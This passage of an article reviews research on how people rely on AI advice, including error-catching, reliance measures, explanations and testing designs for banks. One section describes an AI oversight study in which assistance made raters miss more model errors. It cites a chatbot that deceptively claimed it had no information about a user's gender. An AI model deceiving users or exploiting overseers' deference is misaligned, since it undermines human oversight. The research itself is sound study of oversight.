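The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Time pressure cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without a time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. So a hurried person with good advice did far better than an unhurried person with none, and a hurried person with bad advice got almost everything wrong. (These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.)

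The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the ordinary group, and their accuracy on those questions also rose. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it.

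The "alone" column makes this result less encouraging. People caught more errors with incentives and feedback, but their unaided accuracy rose by even more. As a result, people given faulty advice were now about 19 points less accurate than people working alone, compared with 12 points before. The unaided figure comes from one question per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 is uncertain, but it is a good reason to compare q0 with how the same kind of person does alone under the same conditions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

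### Does it matter that the chatbot was wrong half the time?

Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong on half their questions, so Shaw and Nave's overall averages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The separate scores for when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong are more useful, because anyone can reweight them for a different error rate. If the first experiment's rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, access to it would raise users' accuracy by about 23 percentage points.

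It is harder to say whether q0 itself would change. Participants probably expected a chatbot to be good at puzzles, and following it may have been a sensible habit that the experimenters exploited. Those who received feedback could learn how bad it was, and they became more suspicious. Users of a chatbot that was rarely wrong might catch an even smaller share of its errors. On the other hand, the planted errors were the answers that intuition suggests, whereas some real errors look odd and are easier to notice.

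Planting errors also helps because real ones can be too rare to study. If a system is right 99% of the time, a test of 1,000 cases will contain about ten errors, and an error-catching rate of 20% would mean that people caught two of them. A hospital could collect cases for years before it had a reliable estimate. Planting errors solves this, but it makes the system less like the one people normally use.

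In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more typical error rates. The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and judgements about whether videos were fake. The AI was right 77% of the time. Their estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. This drop was much smaller than the one in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

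### Assistance for people who check AI systems

Catching errors matters most when it is the whole job. Shi and colleagues studied AI oversight tasks, such as judging whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items in July and August 2026. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human judgement.

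The study tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each but no indication of its confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares assisted with unassisted raters. "Model" means Sonnet in the first column of results and Gemini in the second.

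| | Three suggestions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was right (q1) | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong (q0) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters caught fewer of the model's errors. For example, their accuracy on detailed plans that would have had a robot do something unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with subtasks.

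Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and can't confirm from their records that they assigned people at random. They also scored raters by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but raters didn't always see that answer. On two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted. Some of the fall in error-catching could therefore come from different people or worse advice rather than from deference.

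Raters' choices suggest that deference was at least part of the explanation. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

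In one case, chosen because assistance had an unusually large effect, a chatbot assumed in an answer that the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw suggestions said it was not deceptive, even though the screen showed the right answer and a reason for it.

Shi and colleagues also describe how unequal panel sizes can distort this kind of study. On one dataset, some early data had about seven unassisted answers per question and about three assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful when the difference was only in the number of voters. They removed the early data. Error-catching rates are comparable only between panels of the same size.

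### Choosing between the person and the model

Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone and 62.5% for the raters alone. With assistance, the share of items that raters got right and the model got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7% for Sonnet and from 13.2% to about 8% for Gemini.

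On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than the raters overall. The raters were useful because their mistakes were different from Sonnet's. How much a checker's errors overlap with the system's can matter more than the checker's average score.

A real selector has no answer key, so it has to guess which source is right. It improves on the model only if it gives people more cases where they are right and the model is wrong than cases where the reverse is true. Shi and colleagues tested selectors in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of person with model. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source for everything, although some combinations did help. Pooled across all the held-out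 items, unassisted raters and Sonnet together reached about 68%, one point above Sonnet alone, but a perfect selector would have reached 79%.

The rules failed mainly because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The same measure was 68% for Gemini's stated confidence and 64% for agreement among the raters, compared with 50% for chance. One learned rule chose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected. Confidence is least useful when a model is consistently wrong. In 39 cases on unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts while the raters were right.

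*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a different effect on error-catching. It showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase could easily be chance.

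Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance, since the suggestions clearly helped only where the model was right. But the error-catching rate didn't fall. The choice of questions may explain why the later study's results differed. Without help, people did badly on these questions, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The model was also unsure, so its second suggestion may often have been worth considering. Because the two studies used different models and questions, the number of suggestions is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

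### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Many researchers instead ask people for an answer, show them the advice and let them revise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. Researchers have not settled on a measure, though. Sixteen studies reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance.

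*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for several of the measures in the table below. The values are for the loan officer in the 1,000-case example, assuming that every question is yes-or-no, her first answers match those she would give alone, and she changes her mind only when the system disagrees with her. Her first answer differs from the system's on 300 applications.

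| Measure | What it counts | Officer's score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the system | 936 of 1,000 (94%) | Whether the system was right |
| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which she adopts the system's answer | 236 of 300 (79%) | Whether she was right to switch |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Disagreements that she ends up getting right | 221 of 300 (74%) | Whether her mistakes come from following or refusing |
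| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that she corrects after right advice | 191 of 225 (85%) | What she does with wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that she keeps despite wrong advice | 30 of 75 (40%) | System errors that she would have missed anyway |

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as how far people move towards the advice. If the officer puts the chance of default at 10%, the system estimates 20% and she settles on 15%, the weight is 0.5. Like the agreement and switch fractions, it measures how much the system influences people but not whether the influence is good.

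Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are only meaningful together, because someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. The pair comes closest to measuring the skill people need when taking advice, which is to give up wrong answers and keep right ones.

Relative self-reliance is easily confused with the error-catching rate, but the two have different denominators. The officer ends up right on 30 of the 150 cases the system gets wrong, so her error-catching rate is 20%, and the other 80% of the system's errors get through. She was right on 75 of those 150 cases before seeing the advice, so her relative self-reliance is 40%, which is the share of her own right answers that she keeps after seeing the system's wrong advice. An officer who knew very little could have perfect self-reliance and still catch almost no errors, because she would have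 few right answers to keep.

Studies also define "overreliance" differently. Suppose the officer's first answer is wrong, the system gives the same wrong answer and she keeps it. Raees and Papangelis show that one common approach counts this as overreliance, while the relative-reliance approach leaves it out because there was no disagreement. Under the first approach, the officer over-relies on 120 of the system's 150 errors. In only 45 of those cases did she switch from a right answer to the system's wrong one. She would have got the other 75 wrong by herself.

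All measures that need a first answer require people to commit before they see the advice, which may make them think harder and so behave differently from people who see a score as soon as they open the file. Comparing q0 and q1 between assisted and unassisted groups avoids this problem, but it can't show which answers people changed.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates two reasons people follow bad advice. They may be unable to tell it from good advice, or they may be inclined to follow advice in general. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains the two quantities involved. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise. The response criterion is how much evidence they need before they act.

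Applied to advice, d′ compares how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The table applies the formula to the follow rates Shaw and Nave reported for questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

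| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Incentives and feedback seem to have made people better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious, since they followed more of the right advice as well as less of the wrong. Under time pressure, people showed no sign of being able to tell the difference. (The values are rough, because they pool people and questions that differ a good deal.)

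Berger and colleagues used the same theory, but their participants rejected most advice that contradicted them, whereas Shaw and Nave's followed most of the advice they asked for. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.4, close to the values for Shaw and Nave's participants under ordinary conditions. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Berger and colleagues count only disagreements. Still, neither group was good at distinguishing good advice from bad, and telling people to trust the AI less might have helped Shaw and Nave's participants but hurt Berger's.

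Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having a person and the AI answer separately and asking a second person to settle any disagreement. Averaged over the ten datasets, this method was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people advice. But where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. An organisation that cared mainly about catching the AI's errors might reasonably prefer giving people advice, despite its lower average accuracy.

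The main weakness of d′ is that it doesn't show where the ability comes from. An officer who works out every answer herself and agrees with the system when it is right will look sensitive to the quality of advice, even if she never reads it. The measure also gives full credit for swapping one wrong answer for another, which Shaw and Nave's participants did on 7% of the questions where they consulted faulty advice. And a high d′ doesn't mean a person follows advice as often as she should, because the best criterion depends on the payoffs.

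*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people's results with those of the best possible use of the two recommendations. This is a fairer target than the perfect selector, which knows who is right in every case, because even an ideal decision-maker will sometimes choose wrongly if nothing in the officer's answer or the system's shows which is correct. But the comparison again requires the person's own answer before she sees the advice.

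For a bank or hospital, the most useful minimum set of scores is probably q0 and q1 with and without the system, plus relative self-reliance if staff record a first answer. All of these scores treat each case as a choice between right and wrong answers, so an officer who suspends judgement and asks for another document gets no credit, even when that is the best choice.

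## Testing whether the interface discourages questions

A loan officer who doesn't know enough to tell whether an applicant meets the bank's requirements can suspend judgement, or decline to answer, and ask for another document. The way an AI system presents its advice can make her less likely to do this, even when the advice is no better.

An interface may show a user the recommendation before she has formed her own view, or without her asking for it. The wording may be fluent and certain, with a polished explanation. The screen may have buttons for approving and refusing but none for "not known". Any of these could make the advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. Researchers can test this by changing the presentation while keeping the advice the same.

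### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People typed their answers and could always decline to give one. A blank, an "I don't know" or random typing counted as suspended judgement, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

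The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. For example, it answered that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, when she actually drives a Toyota Aygo, and added that the car reflects her "practical and resourceful nature".

In experiment 1a, people with access to the AI could send each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so experiment 1b and the later experiments used stored wrong answers instead. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for suspending judgement. In experiment 2, people also said how confident they were after every question. In experiment 3, they no longer did this, but they were reminded of the payments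 each time. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

Each cell below gives the share of questions without the AI, then with it. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Suspended judgement | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% → 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
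| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

People with the AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They also gave fewer correct answers, so the advice did more than fill in blanks. Some people must have dropped answers that they would otherwise have got right. (The marking may have added to this. "A car" counted as a correct answer about Monica, so someone who would have written that could go wrong by copying the model's more specific answer.)

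The AI also made people much more confident. In experiment 2, unpaid people without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with it rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right. The scale didn't ask for a probability, so confidence and accuracy are only roughly comparable, but the gap between them was about 2 points without the AI and 66 with it.

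Payment helped a little. People consulted the AI less often when they were paid, on 4.9 of six questions rather than 5.4 in experiment 2, and on 4.5 rather than 5.3 in experiment 3. In all three experiments, people with the AI gave more correct answers when they were paid, and in experiments 3 and 4 they also suspended judgement more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on suspended judgement, but found no good evidence that it did.

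At the rates in the table, a paid person would lose between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions with the AI, and between 3 and 8 cents without it. Someone who declined every question would lose nothing, so even people without the AI answered somewhat too often.

Experiments 3 and 4 had similar results, so it seemed to matter little whether people had asked for the advice. But people in experiment 3 consulted the AI on most questions anyway, which limited how much worse unrequested advice could make the results. Questions on which few people would seek help would better test the effects of search summaries and writing assistants that offer suggestions unprompted.

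### Was it unreasonable to trust the model?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspended judgement can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants didn't know that, or that the researchers had chosen the questions to make it fail. Someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right could reasonably expect it to be right about the colour of a football shirt. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried three commercial models in July 2026, all three were wrong about Monica's car but often right on the other questions.

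Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set themselves a lower threshold for answering once they have read a fluent reply. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold and believed they had passed it. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who is 76% sure should therefore answer whether or not they are paid, so payment should have little effect on how often they decline.

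The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If people have become too willing to answer, a larger penalty for mistakes or a prominent "don't know" button might help. If they are mistaken about the model, they need to learn where it fails. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't settle whether the cause is trust in the AI, a sense that committing to an answer has fewer downsides, or fluent wording that removes the feeling of doubt.

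The experiments demonstrate that people often don't notice bad advice. But because the questions were chosen so that the AI would fail, the accuracy figures can't show how much harm access to AI does in ordinary use. With an AI that is usually right, saying "I don't know" less often would mostly be an improvement. The experiments didn't test such an AI, but suspended judgement might well fall as far with one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research arguing that an organisation must pay people more to keep reviewing carefully as the AI becomes more reliable.

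### Advice that comes first

People who see an answer early may anchor on it and adjust too little to later evidence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the AI-written summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. The 278 participants read about a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they saw the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. They rated the product after each step.

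The researchers edited each summary into a positive and a negative version that discussed the same features. Their estimates imply that the summary moved people's attitude to the product in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

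Part of this difference is probably sensible, because someone who has just read the reviews has less to learn from a summary of them. The experiment also had no right answers, so it shows how order changes people's opinions but not whether it makes those opinions worse. Real summaries are usually more balanced than the edited ones. Still, many shoppers who see a favourable summary first will never scroll down to the reviews that could correct it.

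People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. The AI summary moved them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only about 16%. So to find out whether a score sways its officers, a bank can't just ask them. It would need to compare officers who see the score first with officers who read the file first.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

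An officer who sees the score first could still correct it by checking the file carefully. But her checks may show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers favourable conditions for checking GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, each person worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability that each answer was correct, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

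Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their written comments suggest why. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong, and research exposes 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 90 remaining answers, 75 are right, so a checker who finds nothing against an answer should raise her confidence in it from 75% to 83%. But if her confidence in the 10 exposed answers falls to zero, her average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose.

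This looks like bias, but an unbiased researcher could also have become more confident. GPT-4 answered only 12 of the questions incorrectly, and online sources may have misled people on those questions in the same way that similar text had misled the model.

Half of the freelancers also received questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. The questions didn't help. Freelancers who received them got 73% right and the others got 74%, while anyone who copied GPT-4 would have got 75%. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when the model was wrong. So encouraging people to ask questions isn't enough if the questions are poor.

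*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, adds a comparison group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They got 73% right, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that some good researchers do better if they don't start from the model's answer.

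The longer paper also reports a more promising result from an earlier experiment, in which 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

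That experiment also shows how people catch errors by asking questions. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people got 72 of them right. In 40 of the 72, they drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was wrong but consistent.

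### Explanations that persuade without informing

A written explanation could help an officer find the mistake in a recommendation. It could also make the recommendation seem better supported than it is, since accepting a coherent set of reasons takes less effort than verifying them. Comparing people who have advice and an explanation with people who have neither can't show what the explanation adds.

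In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) revealed an AI's answer and its explanation one at a time to separate their effects. The 27 participants had to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step.

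| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but not more confident. The explanation slightly raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. If the experiment had shown the answer and explanation together, it would have found gains in both accuracy and confidence, and researchers might have credited the explanation with some of the gain in accuracy.

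Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied explanations in a more realistic setting by asking 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals for new products and services. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, describes 72 as experts and 156 as community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

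Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with the AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, and the effect was largest for recommendations to reject. Both groups with the AI made better decisions than people working alone. The written reasons made people more compliant but didn't improve their decisions further.

A newer version of the research is less favourable to explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with explanations did not. Explanations led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a bad recommendation. The two versions differ on whether people given explanations still did better than people working alone, but in both, explanations increased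 compliance and added no benefit.

Rejections may be especially easy to justify because almost every early proposal has a real weakness that an explanation can point to. The evaluator can confirm that the weakness exists without asking whether it is serious enough to matter. (This is a guess, but a team could test it by asking the AI for reasons on both sides.)

Expertise gave only partial protection. In an interview in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux said that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically than other evaluators did but usually ended up agreeing with the AI, and that using it saved them no time.

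### When explanations help

Explanations had the opposite effect when Cohen and colleagues switched from visual puzzles to logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They divided 80 people into four groups and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
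|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of its right answers. The AI's explanations corrected much of this underreliance and helped people catch errors. People who saw the explanations were more accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in overall accuracy is large.

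The difference between the tasks may come from how easily people could check an explanation. A logic question has its premises on the screen, so a reader can follow the argument and notice a faulty step. It's harder to compare a verbal description with a complicated visual pattern, and an evaluator can't confirm from a proposal that a health project will fail. This fits a finding reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that people may make fewer mistakes from overreliance when the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation change.

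An explanation can also give people a reason to override an AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to make lending decisions using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, people were more likely to reject its profit-maximising recommendation. But people whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A loan officer with a similar incentive could choose never to open the explanations, even if one were available for every score.

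These mixed results are compatible with the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Suppose explanations make officers more likely to follow any advice on yes-or-no questions, so that they follow 85% of correct recommendations instead of 70%, and 55% of wrong ones instead of 40%. If the system is right 80% of the time, the officers' accuracy rises from 68% to 77%, but the share of the system's errors they catch falls from 60% to 45%.

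An average gain can therefore come entirely from people complying more often with a system that is usually right. That is valuable wherever people reject too much good advice, as most of Berger and colleagues' participants did when the AI disagreed with them, but it doesn't mean the explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The LSAT result is better evidence of that kind of help, because people followed more of the right advice and caught more of the errors.

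DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment with primary care physicians and laypeople in which adding explanations to an AI recommendation could do more harm than good in some situations. The effect probably depends on whether the AI is right and whether the reader can check what it has written.

### Uncertainty, length, sources and "not known"

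A system could discourage blind trust by showing how uncertain it is. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer caught somewhat more of its errors than people who saw only its answer. But they also followed its correct advice less often, so their overall accuracy was about the same. Seeing the probabilities seems to have made them more sceptical in general without helping them judge when to doubt the AI.

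Cohen and colleagues also tested showing probabilities on the visual puzzles, with 100 people in five groups. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. These two groups also got advice from different models, which further weakens the comparison.

The probabilities contained useful information that people failed to use. Participants who saw them were right on 60.5% of the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same data, which accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right on 69.5%. They worked it out after the experiment, so it may do less well on new puzzles.

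Hedged wording, such as "I think it may be a Fiat, but I'm not sure", expresses doubt but, unlike a probability, doesn't specify how much. Readers will learn to ignore the hedges if an assistant hedges everything, but hedges could help them decide what to check if the assistant uses them only when it is likely to be wrong. A fair test would therefore compare hedges placed where the model is likely to be wrong with the same number placed at random.

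Length and cited sources could also affect trust. A longer answer contains more detail that sounds like evidence, even if it has no bearing on the conclusion. A citation helps readers who open it, but others may take it as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. None of the experiments described here varied either one while keeping the answer fixed, so the effects of length and citations need separate tests.

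The response options matter too. People without the AI suspended judgement on 17% of questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment 2 but on 32% in experiment 3, when neither group was paid. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating after each question encouraged people in experiment 2 to guess. They didn't test an assistant that sometimes says it doesn't know, which might show users that it's acceptable to say so.

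### A test that a team could run

A bank could use the same approach before it gives its officers a new interface. Suppose it wants to add written explanations to its recommendations. It prepares 40 old applications and assigns officers at random to see the recommendations with or without explanations. The interface is otherwise the same.

Each application needs a correct answer that the bank can establish, such as whether the documents show enough income to meet its lending rule. Repayment would be a poor choice, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The system's recommendation is right in 24 of the applications. In another eight, it contains a planted error that an officer could discover from the file. The last eight are missing an essential document, so the officer should ask for it, but the system recommends approval or refusal anyway.

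The incomplete files are important because, without them, suspending judgement would always count as a failure. The correct recommendations are just as important, since otherwise an interface that made officers distrust everything would look like a success.

| What to record | How to score it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Share of files in which the officer opens the document that settles the question | Officers open it less often |
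| Overrides | Share of recommendations rejected, counted separately for right and wrong ones | Officers reject fewer wrong ones, or more right ones |
| Abstentions | Share of files on which the officer asks for more information, counted separately for complete and incomplete files | Officers ask less often when a document is missing |
| Confidence gap | Average stated chance of being right, minus the share actually right | The gap grows, especially on planted errors |

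The bank should record whether an officer opened the document that could have proved the recommendation wrong, rather than how many documents she opened, because the number of checks is not a good measure by itself. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. People who ended up with the wrong answer had sent more messages on average than those who ended up with the right one (5.6 compared with 4.5). They may have asked more when a question was hard.

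Asking for confidence may change how often officers abstain. The bank could ask only a randomly chosen half of the officers in each group for their confidence, then compare how often the two halves abstain.

An explanation also changes more than presentation, since it may give the officer facts they would otherwise have missed. A third group could see an explanation of the same length that restates the recommendation fluently but adds no evidence. If both kinds of explanation raise compliance equally, the facts are probably not what persuades people. The bank could test placement, hedging, length, citations and a "not enough information" button the same way, changing one feature at a time.

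The bank would need about 170 decisions on planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error-catching rate from 50% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes every decision is independent, which is not true of decisions by the same officer. With eight planted errors per officer and a modest correlation between each officer's decisions, the bank would need about 36 officers in each group. A smaller bank could have each officer use both versions on different files, in random order, but habits from the first version might carry over to the second.

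Planted errors should appear only in old or invented applications, so that they harm no real applicant. They will be much more common than the system's real errors, so officers may become unusually careful. If officers still miss many planted errors, they will probably miss at least as large a share of similar errors in their daily work.

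## Testing judgement after the assistant is removed

When a loan officer uses a scoring system, her decisions can't show whether she is getting better at judging applications herself or forgetting how. To find out, the bank has to test her without the system.

A withdrawal test has four steps. The bank first measures how well its officers judge applications unaided. It then randomly assigns them to work with or without the system for a while. Next, it removes the system, and both groups judge new applications. Finally, it tests both groups again weeks or months later.

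The group without the system matters because scores may change during a study for reasons unrelated to AI. People may tire or improve with practice, and later cases may be harder. These effects apply to both groups, so the difference between them reflects the assistance. The first test shows whether officers who finish behind the comparison group have got worse or only failed to improve. New cases stop people from scoring well by remembering the system's answers, and the delayed test separates a lasting change from the brief disruption of losing a tool. A careful researcher also removes something from the comparison group's screen, such as a page of tips, because any sudden change might distract people.

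Low scores after removal can have three causes, which call for different remedies. The officers may have lost a skill they had, never acquired a skill that the others learned through practice (some medical researchers call this "never-skilling"), or stopped trying. The invented figures below show how a full test could tell these causes apart.

| Officers | Before | Just after removal | A month later, with a bonus for accuracy |
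|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the system | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Had it and lost skill | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Had it and never acquired the new skill | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Had it and stopped trying | 60% | 52% | 70% |

Testing officers just after the assistant is removed cannot distinguish those who have lost skill from those who have stopped trying. Most published studies end at that point or earlier.

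### Fractions and reading after a short session with AI

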